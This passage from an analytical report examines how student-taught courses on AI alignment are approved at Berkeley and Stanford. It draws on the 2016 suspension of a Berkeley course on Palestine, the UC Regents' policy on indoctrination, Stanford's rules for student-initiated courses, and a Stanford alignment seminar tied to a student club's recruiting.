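The survey also finds the same broad structure in all the university courses it reviewed. Students first learn how machine learning and generative models work, then study safety topics such as robustness, interpretability and alignment, and finally test systems, analyse failures and propose remedies. This outline is the closest thing to a list of topics for the DeCal, but it is too general to show what students read in any given week. The survey gives more specific topics for Carnegie Mellon, including data poisoning and attacks that get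 a model to ignore its safety training.

The DeCal differs most clearly from the Stanford and Princeton courses in its main assignments. Its students do several small projects, while Stanford's course ends with a final project and Princeton's with a final talk. Student teachers have good reasons to prefer small projects, which are easier to mark and which beginners can finish. Stanford's course also had more teaching time to prepare students for a large project, since it met twice a week in autumn 2024, according to its schedule (Stanford, 2024).

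The DeCal's written description doesn't give the number of units and fits either one or two. In a hypothetical one-unit version, students could spend 12 hours in class, 12 on reading, six on reflections and 15 on two projects, for a total of 45. In a hypothetical two-unit version, they could spend 18 hours in class, 30 on reading, six on reflections and 36 on three projects, for a total of 90. Each project in the one-unit version would take seven and a half hours, which is long enough to run prepared code and change a few settings. Each project in the two-unit version would take 12 hours, in which a student who already programs could test a simple idea of their own.

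### Whether the rules explain the readings and projects

The available evidence suggests that Berkeley's rule on academic readings does little to move alignment courses away from forum posts and towards research papers.

The Greater Good, a course that ran for credit at least three times, is one reason to doubt it. Of its 26 readings, 25 have links, and none of the links leads to an academic journal or a scholarly book. Three lead to newspapers or magazines, and three to posts on the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the others lead to personal blogs or the websites of effective altruist organisations, including five to the charity evaluator GiveWell. The checklist may have been worded differently in 2016, but if the rule was the same, this reading list satisfied it.

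BASIS also runs a policy fellowship, a reading programme that carries no credit and so doesn't have to meet the rule. Of the 11 readings in its first three weeks, five are research papers or extracts from them and two are substantial reports, whereas the credit course, which is subject to the rule, assigned no papers. The fellowship's readings include sections of a long paper by Hendrycks and colleagues on catastrophic risks and the international scientific report written for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The organisers adapted the list from one by a student group at Harvard.

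The two lists cover different subjects and were written about ten years apart, which probably explains most of the contrast. By the time Berkeley students started teaching AI safety, researchers had published a good deal of introductory material as papers, and a facilitator would have assigned some of it with or without the requirement. The requirement's most likely effect on an alignment course is to rule out a reading list with no scholarly work, which few facilitators would now write. This is an inference, since the DeCal's reading list is missing.

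The rule requiring a paper or project explains why the DeCal had at least one substantial piece of work. It doesn't explain the choice of coding, since an essay would have met the requirement and would have been easier for a student to set and for a sponsor outside computer science to check. It also doesn't explain why the DeCal had two or three projects, since the rule calls for only one.

The course's purpose better explains the coding work. The organisers describe their group as interested in robust, interpretable and safe machine learning systems, and they used the course to prepare newcomers for research. Someone joining a research project needs to be able to run code. Berkeley's guidance that work due in the last week shouldn't count for much more than earlier work may then have encouraged the organisers to spread the coding over several exercises.

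Students may also want to code. Tan and colleagues deliberately left programming out of their seven-week course and asked its 35 students to analyse risks and plan evaluations instead. Of the 19 who answered the survey at the end, 11 gave the top rating for how well they had learned to reason about ethics and safety, but several wanted something more hands-on, and one asked for "more technical with actual coding". Some would have been satisfied with a short demonstration by the instructor. Only about half the class responded, so the others may have felt differently.

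UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) describes a faculty-run graduate reading group, organised by a statistician, a philosopher and a doctoral student. Participants read one or two papers a week, and a limited number can earn two units for attendance, participation and a group project. Like the student-taught course, the group combines reading, discussion and practical work, but the rules for student-taught courses don't apply to it. The format seems to suit the subject whether students or faculty teach it.

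### How old the reading list gets

Facilitators have to submit their reading list before the term in which they teach, and AI research moves quickly. For spring 2026, the usual deadline was 12 November 2025.

The faculty-run reading group gives a check on the calendar. It numbered its weeks from 23 January to week 15, which falls on 1 May if the numbering includes spring break and 8 May if it doesn't. A weekly course on the same calendar would have had a list ten weeks old at its first class and 24 or 25 weeks old at its last. That is between five and a half and six months, so "about six months" is a fair estimate for the end of a spring course. Other cases differ:

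| Course | When the list is due | Age at the first class | Age at the last class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, usual deadline | Mid-November | About 2½ months | 5½ to 6 months |
| Spring, through the physics department | Mid-October | About 3½ months | 6½ to 7 months |
| Autumn, usual deadline | Early April | Almost 5 months | About 8 months |

The autumn figures assume that departments file a month before spring instruction ends, as Berkeley's general rule requires, and that classes run from late August to early December. The summer accounts for most of the difference from spring, so an alignment facilitator who wants current material does better to teach in spring. Reusing a syllabus adds much more to the age of its readings than the deadline does. Readings filed in November 2024 and resubmitted unchanged a year later would be more than 17 months old by the end of spring 2026. Facilitators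 must submit a new form each semester, which gives them a chance to update the readings but doesn't require them to.

These delays matter less than they seem to, because teachers who are free to change their readings often assign older ones. The faculty-run group opened in January 2026 with a 2024 review of interpretability research. The students' policy fellowship pairs papers from 2025 with a 2023 article on why AI progress was unlikely to slow down and a 2017 video explaining neural networks. An explanation of how neural networks learn can stay useful for years, but a six-month delay matters more for a class on the abilities of current models or on a law still under debate.

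A DeCal facilitator has to settle both the readings and the assignments in advance, while professors can leave more undecided. Harvard (2025) promised 13 lectures on the page for its own AI safety course, each with an experiment presented by students, but left the assignments and the project for later. The Berkeley reading group calls its schedule tentative, and UC Berkeley invites participants to suggest papers.

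Facilitators can still keep a course up to date. Since the sponsor is responsible for the course, it seems reasonable for a facilitator to replace a reading during the term with the sponsor's approval, perhaps at a weekly meeting. This is an inference, and a cautious facilitator would ask the department first. It would be safer to build the flexibility into the proposal, with a syllabus that names a permanent paper for each week and reserves one hour for recent work on the same topic, to be chosen nearer the time. In a two-unit course lasting 12 weeks, this would leave 12 of the 90 hours open without changing the total on the worksheet. The sponsor would also have a specific reading to approve each week.

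Coding exercises that depend on a company's online model may stop working, because the company may change or withdraw the model between November and May. Exercises that use a small model students can download will still run at the end of the semester, although that model will be further behind the best ones.

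## The Berkeley course on Palestine suspended in 2016

The records of Berkeley's AI safety course don't show who would have made the final decision if someone had objected to its syllabus, and the clearest evidence comes from a course on a different subject. On 13 September 2016, a Berkeley dean suspended a one-unit DeCal called Palestine: A Settler Colonial Analysis, which had met once. She reinstated it six days later, with one word of the title changed.

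### From complaint to reinstatement

Paul Hadweh, a final-year student of peace and conflict studies, designed the course, and the lecturer Hatem Bazian sponsored it through the Department of Ethnic Studies. The syllabus approached Palestinian history through settler colonialism, the idea that newcomers take over a territory by displacing the people who live there. According to KQED's *UC Berkeley Reinstates Palestine History Class After Outcry* (2016), 31 students came to a class with 24 places. Hadweh raised the limit, and 26 enrolled.

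A week after that first class, 43 Jewish, civil rights and education groups wrote to the chancellor. San Diego Jewish World (2016) printed their letter and the reply. The groups said the course was meant to indoctrinate students against Israel. Students had to present "decolonial alternatives to the current situation", which the groups took to mean eliminating Israel. They also said every reading was biased against Israel. Both guest speakers, including Bazian, the sponsor, had supported an academic boycott of Israel. The groups asked the university to add the Regents' policy on course content to the checklists for student-taught courses, and to have the Academic Senate's course committee (COCI) check future proposals against it, but they did not ask Berkeley to suspend the course.

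The groups sent their letter at 7:35 a.m. At 10:26 the chancellor's office replied that the course's approval was suspended because the facilitator had not followed the approval procedures. It added that the executive dean of the College of Letters and Science was "very concerned" about any course that "espouses a single political viewpoint" or seems to offer a forum for political organising. Berkeley therefore gave a procedural reason and also complained about content on the first day, although its spokesman later told a student newspaper that content had nothing to do with the suspension.

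The procedural charge against Hadweh was weak. The spokesman told reporters that Hadweh should have sent his proposal to the dean, Carla Hesse. But Wilson (2016), a blogger for the American Association of University Professors and a harsh critic of the suspension, found that the DeCal website had said since autumn 2014 that facilitators no longer needed to send proposals to the dean. Hesse told him that another official had dropped the requirement without telling her. The university then said that an acting chair had approved the course over the summer without the authority to approve autumn courses. Wilson asked for a written rule limiting that authority and had not received one when he published. Even if such a rule existed, a student could hardly have been expected to know it.

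Hesse (2016), in *Dean Hesse Rescinds Suspension of Palestine Class*, a letter to department chairs, gave a milder account. She wrote that she had suspended the course because neither she nor the permanent chair had formally heard of it or seen the syllabus. After meeting the chair, Bazian and Hadweh, she considered the procedural problem settled but asked them to address why a course solely on Palestine belonged in Ethnic Studies, whether a political agenda in the syllabus limited open inquiry, and whether the aim to "explore the possibilities of a decolonized Palestine" crossed from teaching into advocacy.

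Hadweh replied that he had completed every step and that the sponsor, the department and COCI had all approved the course. His lawyers argued in a letter to the chancellor, Palestine Legal's *Suspension of Ethnic Studies 198* (2016), that suspending a course for its viewpoint violated the First Amendment, which binds Berkeley as a public university. They also pointed to other DeCals running that semester. One on Marxism assigned Marx, Lenin and Gramsci but not Adam Smith, one called Copwatch involved students in community organising, and one on the Navajo Nation required a week-long service trip. The lawyers demanded the course's reinstatement and a written apology.

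The department's executive committee, four senior professors, reviewed the course within the week and voted unanimously to reinstate it. In *Department assessment of ES 198*, the chair, Huhndorf (2016), reported that the committee had read the materials and met Hadweh. The department's own professors often assigned several of the readings. "Nothing in the syllabus indicates that a single viewpoint is taught uncritically," she wrote, adding that no one-credit course could cover every view of such a complex topic. She also called an open letter from the enrolled students compelling evidence of open debate. That seems too strong, because the class had met only once and had spent part of that meeting agreeing on rules for discussion. The students could describe what they expected of the course but could say little about how Hadweh taught it.

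By then Hadweh, Bazian and Huhndorf had revised the syllabus. "Analysis" in the title became "Inquiry", and the sentence about exploring a decolonized Palestine became a question that began "What might decolonization mean in this context". Wilson (2016) compared the two versions in a later post and found the readings and schedule almost identical, with no new authors. Both Hadweh's lawyer and the director of AMCHA, which had organised the complaint, called the changes cosmetic, according to Middle East Forum's *Carla Hesse Rescinds Suspension of Controversial DeCal on Palestine*, a news report reposted by an organisation that had signed the complaint.

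Whether the dean demanded these changes is still in dispute. Hesse wrote that she "did not request or require any revisions" and had only asked for clarification. Hadweh and Bazian told Wilson that Hesse would not consider reinstating the course without changes. Huhndorf, whose account falls between these, understood that the department had to answer questions about compliance, which she distinguished from revising the content. Whatever Hesse said in the meeting, a facilitator whose course is already suspended will probably take a dean's question about a sentence as an instruction to rewrite it.

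The class met on Tuesday evenings, so it seems to have missed one meeting because of the suspension. Hadweh's lawyers said that he received a barrage of harassing emails. The day after the reinstatement, the Academic Senate condemned the administration's "disturbing lack of transparency" and its disregard for faculty control of the curriculum, according to Middle East Forum's *Cal Officials Reverse Course, Reinstate Controversial Class on Palestine*, another reposted news report.

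### The Regents' policy on course content

Both sides relied on the UC Regents' *Regents Policy 2301* (1970, amended 2005), which holds that the university has a contract with its students. Under it, the university owes them a good education and grades that mean something to other universities and employers. The Regents must also see that the university "remain aloof from politics". The policy gives three examples of misusing a classroom: using it for "political indoctrination", using it for purposes other than those of the course, and giving grades that students haven't earned.

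The policy doesn't define indoctrination or specify who decides whether it has happened. It also affirms the free exchange of ideas and the pursuit of truth, "popular or unpopular", so a complainant and a defender can each quote it in their favour.

The fullest attempt to fill the gap came from a task force of professors, convened after a Berkeley graduate student's course on Palestinian resistance caused an outcry in 2002. The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Course Description Task Force* (2003) allows a course to take a definite perspective, whether feminist or free-market, without presenting every side of a debate, but the programme of study as a whole should offer a wide range. An instructor may not add educationally unnecessary material just to preach, or suggest that grades depend on agreement. When a case is unclear, the instructor should get the benefit of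 the doubt, particularly on controversial subjects, where administrators will be tempted to tone things down.

The task force, writing about faculty and graduate instructors, said that graduate instructors don't have the faculty's academic freedom. Undergraduates are in a similar position. The university's academic freedom policy lets students teach under supervision and share in the freedom to present ideas and lead discussions, but the faculty keep authority over the whole course, including its content. A facilitator's freedom to choose a one-sided reading list therefore depends heavily on professors who are willing to defend it.

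The university had already applied all this to a very similar course. In spring 2015, outside groups complained about Palestinian Voices, a one-unit student-taught course at UC Riverside, and the systemwide president's office asked the campus to review it. In *UCR Review of the Spring 2015 “Palestinian Voices” Student-Led Course*, Kidder (2015), Riverside's chief compliance officer, found no breach of the policy. Professors had vetted the course at several levels, and no enrolled student was known to have complained. Kidder concluded that outsiders' objections were not enough reason to second-guess the professors' judgment. The campus did not suspend the course during the review.

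### Whether credit creates a duty to intervene

The argument for intervening is based on the course carrying credit. A reading group can be as partisan as its members like, but a university that awards units certifies that students learned something worthwhile, and the public pays for part of it. On this view, administrators have to check for indoctrination if professors don't. AMCHA's director argued after the reinstatement that the administration must step in when the faculty aren't doing their job.

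Some of the facts support it. The groups said the 2016 checklists never mentioned the Regents' policy, so nobody who approved a DeCal had to consider it. The permanent chair had not seen the syllabus. The sponsor, who was supposed to provide an independent check, was a well-known activist on the same side as the facilitator and was also a guest speaker. Huhndorf's assessment described the authors as academics, journalists and organisations such as the United Nations. This counters the charge that the course wasn't scholarly, but not the charge that all the authors agreed.

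The argument is harder to apply to the suspension. Indoctrination depends mostly on how someone teaches, and no administrator had watched Hadweh teach. The students had chosen an optional course whose title made its perspective clear. The outcome is also hard to reconcile with a serious breach. The revised syllabus kept the readings and turned statements into questions, which would not have fixed a syllabus that amounted to indoctrination. If the original syllabus was not indoctrination, there was no reason to stop the class. Hesse could have asked her three questions while the class continued, as Riverside had done.

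The complainants had claimed that the course was the only one of 194 DeCals that was "blatantly politically motivated". The lawyers' comparison with other DeCals weakens the case against the course, though some of their examples are better than others. A course on Marxism naturally assigns Marxists, and students can read them critically. Copwatch is a much better example because its students took part in organising. If the policy forbids organising for credit, Copwatch was a clearer case than the Palestine course, and Berkeley left it alone.

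### Whether the outside complaint made the review improper

Defenders of the course argued that the university had let outsiders overrule its faculty. California Scholars for Academic Freedom (2016), a group of more than 200 academics, called the suspension an unprecedented breach of the academic freedom of both the student and the instructor of record. There was a precedent in 1968, when the Regents cut back Eldridge Cleaver's lectures, but the group's objection doesn't depend on the breach being the first.

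Timing is the best evidence that outside pressure mattered. By its own corrected account, the administration first heard of the course from a faculty member on 26 August, 11 days before the first class, but it did nothing visible until the morning the 43 groups wrote. Berkeley Hillel, a Jewish student organisation, and its international parent body had appealed to the university's president the day before, according to The Forward's *Berkeley Suspends ‘Anti-Israel’ Course Amid Jewish Outcry*. But the faculty member's warning was a sign of concern inside the university too, and Hesse may have been looking into the course before the letters arrived. Outside pressure probably explains why she acted that day, and perhaps why she suspended the course instead of asking about it.

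A university still has reason to consider complaints from outside. Riverside's review also began with them, and it protected the course. An outsider can be right that a syllabus is propaganda, and students who like the course are unlikely to report it. Who decides, and when, matters more. The 2003 task force found that every campus had a Senate committee with the power to withdraw approval from a course. At Berkeley that committee is COCI, and Hesse acknowledged that deans review DeCals but do not approve their academic content. Wilson could find no policy that let a dean suspend one. Hesse claimed only a general responsibility to keep programmes consistent with university policy.

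The law professor Robert Post, whose advice the task force followed, argued that administrators should accept a faculty decision about a course if professors can give good reasons for it, even if the administrators would have decided differently. By that standard, Berkeley should have asked the department for its reasons first. It asked only after it had stopped the class and publicly blamed the student.

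### How the policy has been used since

Berkeley still enforces the policy, recently in the department where an alignment facilitator might look for a sponsor. In October 2025 the chair of electrical engineering and computer sciences told Peyrin Kao, a lecturer, that the university intended to suspend him without pay for the spring 2026 semester. According to UC Berkeley's *Notice of Intent of Suspension without Pay* (2025), Kao had advocated political views at the end of a programming lecture in April 2024 and told a class in 2025 that he was on a hunger strike for Palestinians in Gaza. He had already received a written censure. Open Campus' *UC Berkeley suspends lecturer for sharing pro-Palestinian views in his classroom* (2025) reported the suspension that December, along with academics' objections that it would chill political speech.

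The Middle East Studies Association (2025) argued that the policy covers only indoctrination and interrupting a course or changing its grading to discuss public issues. That reading omits the clause about using a class for purposes other than its own, which best fits Kao's case. The Berkeley Faculty Association (2026) also objected, but acknowledged that it had not seen the students' complaints.

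Kao's offence was making remarks unrelated to the course. A facilitator who argues in an alignment class that AI may cause a catastrophe is on topic, so the case isn't a close precedent. It may still make computer science lecturers more cautious about sponsoring a course motivated by a cause, since the instructor of record, unlike the facilitator, has a job to lose.

### What this implies for an alignment course

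No complaint of this kind against an alignment course is known, so any lesson for such courses is an inference from a dispute about a far more divisive subject. No network of organisations monitors alignment syllabuses the way AMCHA monitors courses on Israel, so a complaint would more likely come from an enrolled student or a sceptical professor. The complainant would also have to show that the course was political, which is plausible for a class that urges students to campaign for a halt to AI development but plainly not for one on how reward training goes wrong.

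Arguing that AI may cause a catastrophe should not by itself get a course suspended. The 2003 standards allow a course to take a position, and a course description that says so gives students fair notice. The trouble in 2016 came from objectives that seemed to assume the conclusion. "Students will understand why advanced AI threatens human survival" has the same weakness as exploring a decolonized Palestine. "How likely is it that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and what evidence would change the estimate?" covers the same readings and lets students answer "very unlikely". Such a rewording would satisfy a dean more easily than a determined critic. The rewording of the Palestine course did not satisfy AMCHA's director.

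Adding sceptical readings is a better answer, though the standards don't demand it. A one-unit course with two hours of reading a week has 24 hours of reading over 12 weeks. Spending half an hour each week on a critic of that week's main text would take six hours, a quarter of the total. Giving sceptics two whole weeks would take only four hours, but the facilitator's side would go unanswered in the other ten weeks. The task force's idea that the whole programme supplies the balance works less well for alignment, because a campus may have only one or two courses on it. Computer science departments teach many courses that treat AI as ordinary engineering, but these rarely discuss whether fears about AI are justified.

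Career material is more open to objection. In 2016 the chancellor's office objected to a course that seemed to offer a forum for political organising, and the Regents' policy forbids using a class for purposes other than its own. An hour on what alignment researchers do is ordinary career advice, but requiring an application to a safety fellowship as the final assignment would use up most of the nine hours that a one-unit course has left for written work, and would make joining the field part of passing. The Greater Good, Berkeley's earlier course on effective altruism, came close to this in 2015, when its winning project was a set of pledge events for students to run as club members. Facilitators can avoid the problem by leaving applications and recruitment to the club, outside class hours and without marks.

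Grading needs an explicit rule for the same reason. A syllabus can state that essays earn marks for their use of evidence and offer at least one question where the expected answer isn't obvious. It would also help if the sponsor read any essay the facilitators want to fail, which shouldn't be many in a class of 26.

The 43 groups also looked into the people behind the course. A similar search on an alignment course might find a facilitator who runs the campus safety club, a funder with a declared interest in AI risk and guest speakers from organisations the funder supports. None of this breaks a rule, but the syllabus should mention it so that students can allow for any bias. Inviting a guest speaker who thinks the risks are exaggerated would probably help more than disclosure.

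Facilitators and sponsors now confirm on the form that the course follows Regents' policies. This closes the gap the groups complained about, though their letter may not have prompted the change. A signature from the permanent chair, rather than a summer substitute, would remove the other procedural excuse for a suspension. But the Palestine course survived because its department could say within days that its own professors taught the same authors. An alignment course would lack that defense if its sponsor came from outside the field and nobody else in the department assigned the literature.

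## Stanford's student-initiated courses and alignment teaching

A Stanford student who wants to teach a course on AI alignment must first find a department that accepts student-taught courses, because departments don't have to sponsor any. Participating departments approve proposals through their own procedures, within university limits. The university's rules don't mention a central committee that receives copies of proposals, like COCI at Berkeley. An alignment syllabus would need approval only from the sponsor and the department.

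### What the university allows

Only undergraduates can propose a student-initiated course, which can carry one or two units and take at most 20 students. Students receive either Satisfactory or No Credit, and nobody can attend without enrolling.

The limit of 20 students is tight for a popular subject. In 2011 The Stanford Daily reported that a student-taught ceramics course had attracted 50 applications for ten places. If 50 students applied for an alignment course, the facilitator would have to turn away at least 30, and the ban on auditing would keep them from sitting in. The university's rules don't cover how to choose among applicants. A facilitator could pick the most enthusiastic, as some do at Berkeley, and would have more occasion to do so with a small class.

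The sponsor must have an active teaching appointment in the department that offers the course and must write a letter agreeing to be the instructor of record. The rules also let an "eligible designee", such as a graduate student with a teaching appointment, be the instructor of record. This suits alignment better than Berkeley's arrangement, since a doctoral student who researches the subject could be formally responsible for the grades. The faculty sponsor would still be responsible for the quality of the teaching and evaluation. The university warns sponsors that they take on "a major supervisory responsibility" if undergraduates present material or evaluate other students, but it lets each sponsor decide what that involves.

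Facilitators need training as well as a sponsor. Under the Faculty Senate's original text, they train at the university's Center for Teaching and Learning, while the newer guidance also accepts training from the sponsor or the department. In 2011 the training consisted of two workshops, one on leading discussions and one on building a syllabus. As at Berkeley, the process does not test whether the facilitator knows the subject.

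Stanford requires less in a proposal than Berkeley does. A proposal needs a summary and rationale, a sample syllabus and the sponsor's letter. The university's rules don't require a worksheet of hours, scholarly reading, or a paper or project, so a facilitator could assign nothing but forum posts if the sponsor and the department agreed. The rules also don't mention indoctrination or balance, and the UC Regents' policy doesn't apply to Stanford, a private university. How one-sided an alignment course could be therefore depends almost entirely on who reviews the proposal.

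### What an activity course counts for

Stanford also gives activity status to athletics classes. The status presumably matters because students can count only a limited number of activity units, from either kind of course, toward a degree. Neither the university's page on student-initiated courses nor the two departmental pages described below gives a limit, so a student who plans to take several such courses would need to check the current degree requirements.

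Two units are about 1 per cent of the 180 that a Stanford degree requires, so a single course would make little difference to most students' progress towards a degree. The students who choose it will therefore mostly be those who already want to learn about alignment.

### How two programmes apply the rules

Two Stanford programmes publish their own versions of the rules. Science, Technology and Society (STS) sets out its procedure in *STS Student-Initiated Courses*, and Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity (CCSRE) updated its guidelines in September 2025.

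| | University rules | STS | CCSRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can propose | Any undergraduate | Any undergraduate | Students with a declared CCSRE major or minor |
| Who can sponsor | Anyone with an active teaching appointment in the department | Anyone with a teaching appointment in the programme | Senior lecturers, associate directors and tenure-line faculty affiliates |
| Who approves | The department | Staff and the director | The academic programmes team |
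| Deadline | Three months before the quarter starts | Five weeks before the previous quarter's classes end | Week 6 of the previous quarter |
| Contact with the sponsor | Whatever the sponsor proposes | Whatever the sponsor proposes | Meetings at least every two weeks |

An alignment facilitator would find STS much easier to approach. A computer science or mathematics student can propose a course there, whereas CCSRE would require the student to declare a minor first. CCSRE also wants the proposal to explain how the course fills "a crucial gap" in what Stanford and the programme offer. That would be hard to show for a general alignment course, though a course on racial bias in AI systems might fit well.

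Of the three, CCSRE has the most specific supervision requirements. It requires a meeting every two weeks, or about five in a ten-week quarter, and the proposal must include the schedule. The student and sponsor must both sign the proposal and the syllabus. If the facilitator later wants to change the syllabus, the sponsor must review and approve the revision, and everyone signs again. This rule is useful for alignment courses because it gives facilitators a clear way to replace readings that new research has made outdated. Berkeley's form doesn't describe a process for such changes.

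STS also bars undergraduates from acting as a "grade proxy", someone who enters grades on an instructor's behalf. A facilitator can still mark the work, since the university allows undergraduates to evaluate other students, but the sponsor or another authorized person has to enter the grade. The rule doesn't ensure that this person has read the work.

The programmes' deadlines are later than the university's. The university's three-month deadline falls at about the start of the previous quarter, the STS deadline at about the end of Week 5, and CCSRE's a week after that. In the introduction to the STS page, the deadline is five weeks before the first day of enrolment for the new quarter, but in the detailed instructions it is five weeks before the last day of classes. Enrolment normally opens before classes end, so the enrolment-based date is earlier and safer. STS moves late requests to the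 next quarter.

The STS procedure also lets a facilitator finish the syllabus after filing the proposal. The title, meeting times, units, sponsor and description must be final by then, but the syllabus isn't due until two weeks after a meeting with the programme's student services officer. If that meeting is a week after the proposal deadline, the syllabus for a spring course is due around the end of Week 8 of the winter quarter. The reading list would then be about four weeks old at the first class and 13 or 14 weeks old at the last. By the end of a spring course at Berkeley, the list is almost twice as old. Most of the difference comes from Stanford's shorter term and later deadline, and having a newer list is an advantage for a subject like alignment.

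### Whether facilitators earn units

The university and STS treat credit for teaching differently. Under the university's rules, a facilitator may be able to earn units through the department's undergraduate teaching apprenticeship course, either for preparation in an earlier quarter or for teaching and marking during the course. The sponsor decides whether to allow this.

Stanford STS, by contrast, says that facilitators are "NOT entitled" to directed reading or independent study units for teaching. A sponsor may agree to supervise directed reading of the academic material that a facilitator uses to prepare, but not the teaching. The two positions are compatible, because the university offers units under one kind of course number and STS refuses them under others. But the STS page doesn't mention an apprenticeship course, so a student who read only that page would probably conclude that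 teaching earns no units. CCSRE offers one unit of Directed Research, or about 30 hours of work, for designing the syllabus in an earlier quarter.

Facilitators can't enrol in their own course if they teach or assess in it, or if they played a substantive part in designing its assignments. Read literally, this rule would let someone enrol who only helped to choose the readings. If a student club planned an alignment course, one member could write the assignments and lead the classes while the others, who had drafted the reading list, enrolled for credit. A sponsor might reasonably object that they would be taking up some of the course's 20 places.

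### An AI course with a public record

The best-documented student-initiated AI course at Stanford is about the social uses of AI, not alignment. Two student groups, CS + Social Good and the Stanford AI Group, launched it in spring 2018. According to The Stanford Daily's *Classy classes* (2018), three undergraduates designed and taught it, and two other students helped coordinate guest lecturers. It covered machine learning techniques and the dangers of biased and insecure systems. Students had to apply, but the organisers encouraged applications from any department and from graduate students. One of the teachers called it "the most accessible technical AI class offered at Stanford".

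The course was still running seven years later. CS + Social Good's *CS 21SI* (2025) lists it as a two-unit course with two student coordinators and Chris Piech as faculty sponsor. The class met for an hour and 50 minutes on ten Wednesdays, and students did three homework assignments and a final presentation. Five meetings were invited talks, including one by Piech about his own lab. The other five covered machine learning and AI ethics, human-computer interaction, natural language processing, computer vision and reinforcement learning.

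Facilitators of an alignment course could copy much of this. Inviting speakers for half the meetings means the facilitators teach less, and students hear from specialists even if the course's sponsor isn't one. The homework shows that a student-initiated course can assign technical work even though no rule requires it.

The course is named for a cause, social good, and its founders were open about this. One of them told the Daily that it was "not an AI class" but a social good class that uses AI. There seems to be no record of anyone complaining. But few people object to social good, so the course's long life is weak evidence of how Stanford would treat a class based on a prediction of catastrophe.

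### The student-taught alignment course

Stanford students have taught an alignment course under these rules, but very little about it is public. *Resume November 2024* (Fronsdal, 2024) lists "AI Alignment (STS 10SI)" among relevant Stanford courses. Stanford reserves the SI suffix for student-initiated courses, so this one presumably had a sponsor with a teaching appointment in STS and followed the limits on units, class size and grading.

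A republished Washington Post feature probably describes the same course. According to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), Gabriel Mukobi, a student who had helped to organise the club Stanford AI Alignment, emailed student mailing lists in September 2022 to advertise a student-led, for-credit seminar on AI safety. The email described a world without disease or poverty if developers gave AI systems human values, and "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment" if they failed. It offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. The article doesn't give a course number, but the dates fit, and two separate student-taught credit courses on alignment at one university would be surprising.

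The course's sponsor, syllabus, assignments, number of units and list of quarters taught don't seem to be public. Stanford's 2022–23 course catalogue should show the units and the instructor of record.

The club's plans give some idea of the seminar's content. The summer before it began, Mukobi proposed in *The Tree of Life* that most students start with a reading group using the technical curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, later called AI Safety Fundamentals. Those better suited to policy would take a governance version. Mukobi described these groups as a "funnel": organisers would recruit widely, use the reading group to test which students were suited to the field, and then help the promising ones into careers. Mukobi expected many to drop out after finding that they didn't want to work in AI safety, and regarded this as normal. The plan doesn't mention academic credit, and in June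 2023 Mukobi added that the club's first year had "diverged significantly" from parts of it, so it shows only what the organisers wanted some months before the seminar.

In the plan, Mukobi worried at length about losing good students who were too busy or forgot to do the readings, and suggested reminders, free snacks and a shared spreadsheet in which each student would write a question. Credit would have kept students more reliably, since a student who stops coming gets No Credit. It also reserves time in a student's timetable that an uncredited group has to compete for.

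But the same feature makes the funnel more questionable. Stanford AI Alignment says its mission is to accelerate students into "highly-impactful careers in AI safety", build a community and do research. If the club used the credit course as its main entry point, Stanford was awarding units for the first stage of recruitment. Students could still learn a lot from it. But even though the published rules don't require anyone to ask, a sponsor would have had good reason to check whether the facilitators judged students on their understanding or on their promise as future colleagues.

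Outside money makes that question more pressing. The newspaper feature reports that Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to two Stanford academics, Paul Edwards and Steve Luby, to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which also sponsors a student group. Open Philanthropy had separately started a fellowship that paid undergraduate leaders of such groups up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for group expenses. It's unclear whether any of the seminar's facilitators held one of these fellowships. Stanford's rules for student-initiated courses don't require facilitators or sponsors to disclose outside funding, so students might not have known if one did.

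### Who would have judged it

The club had planned to keep its distance from most professors. In a passage that the feature quotes, Mukobi wrote that the group would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", to protect its reputation while the field still seemed odd to outsiders. The club couldn't avoid professors entirely if it wanted to run a credit course, because the course needed a sponsor, but it needed only one, who didn't have to be a computer scientist.

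That may explain why the course had an STS number. Edwards teaches in STS, and a Stanford course page from winter 2025 lists him as the programme's director, who must approve STS proposals. It is unclear whether he already held the post in 2022 or was involved in approving STS 10SI. If he was involved, the course had a reviewer who knew the subject and disagreed with much of what its facilitators believed. In 2018 Edwards had helped create a first-year class on preventing human extinction, which covered AI as one of four threats. He told the newspaper in 2023 that he considered climate change a bigger danger than rogue AI, and he dismissed the idea that AI could take over the computers needed to end humanity.

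Edwards also found the forum posts that alignment students relied on very readable, and noticed that their writers revised them in response to comments, much as authors do in peer review. But he thought that experts didn't vet them, and described "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". A reviewer with these opinions could have asked for journal articles and sceptical authors, or could have let the course go ahead because students had chosen it. Either way, he would have been better informed about a proposal than a chair who had never heard of the field.

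By mid-2023 Stanford was preparing to teach the subject itself. Edwards said that a new postdoctoral fellow would lead a class on alignment in the computer science department and that it would be "a regular Stanford class", not one taught by students or outsiders. That fellow was evidently Max Lamparth. According to Stanford's *Max Lamparth*, he created CS 120 with Edwards, Luby and the computer scientist Clark Barrett as advisers. The student-initiated course and Lamparth's are easy to confuse in a catalogue search, because SERI's *Courses* also lists an "Introduction to AI Safety" as STS 10. That course is Lamparth's and carries three units, more than any student-initiated course can.

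It is unclear whether students taught STS 10SI again after 2023. Showing that it fills a gap, the scheme's main requirement in 2011, would now be harder. The SERI list also includes a class on AI governance, and Fronsdal lists a course called Aligning Superintelligence and a teaching assistantship for Research in AI Alignment. A student who wanted to teach alignment at Stanford today would probably need a narrower topic, such as recent work on one technique, or a format that the regular classes don't offer.

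### Hours and reach

A two-unit course at Stanford involves 60 hours of work over ten weeks. CS 21SI is a realistic example of how those hours divide. Its ten meetings take about 18 hours, which leaves just over four hours a week for other work. Students had two weeks for each of the three homework assignments, so an assignment that used all the non-meeting time in those weeks would take a little over eight hours. That leaves about 17 hours for the final presentation and any reading. The other two columns show invented alignment courses.

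| Kind of work | CS 21SI (two units) | Alignment (two units) | Alignment (one unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class time | 18.3 hours | 1.5 hours × 10 = 15 | 1 hour × 10 = 10 |
| Reading | Included below | 2 hours × 10 = 20 | 1.5 hours × 10 = 15 |
| Homework or short responses | 8.3 hours × 3 = 25 | 0.5 hours × 10 = 5 | 0 |
| Final project, presentation or essay | 16.7 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours |
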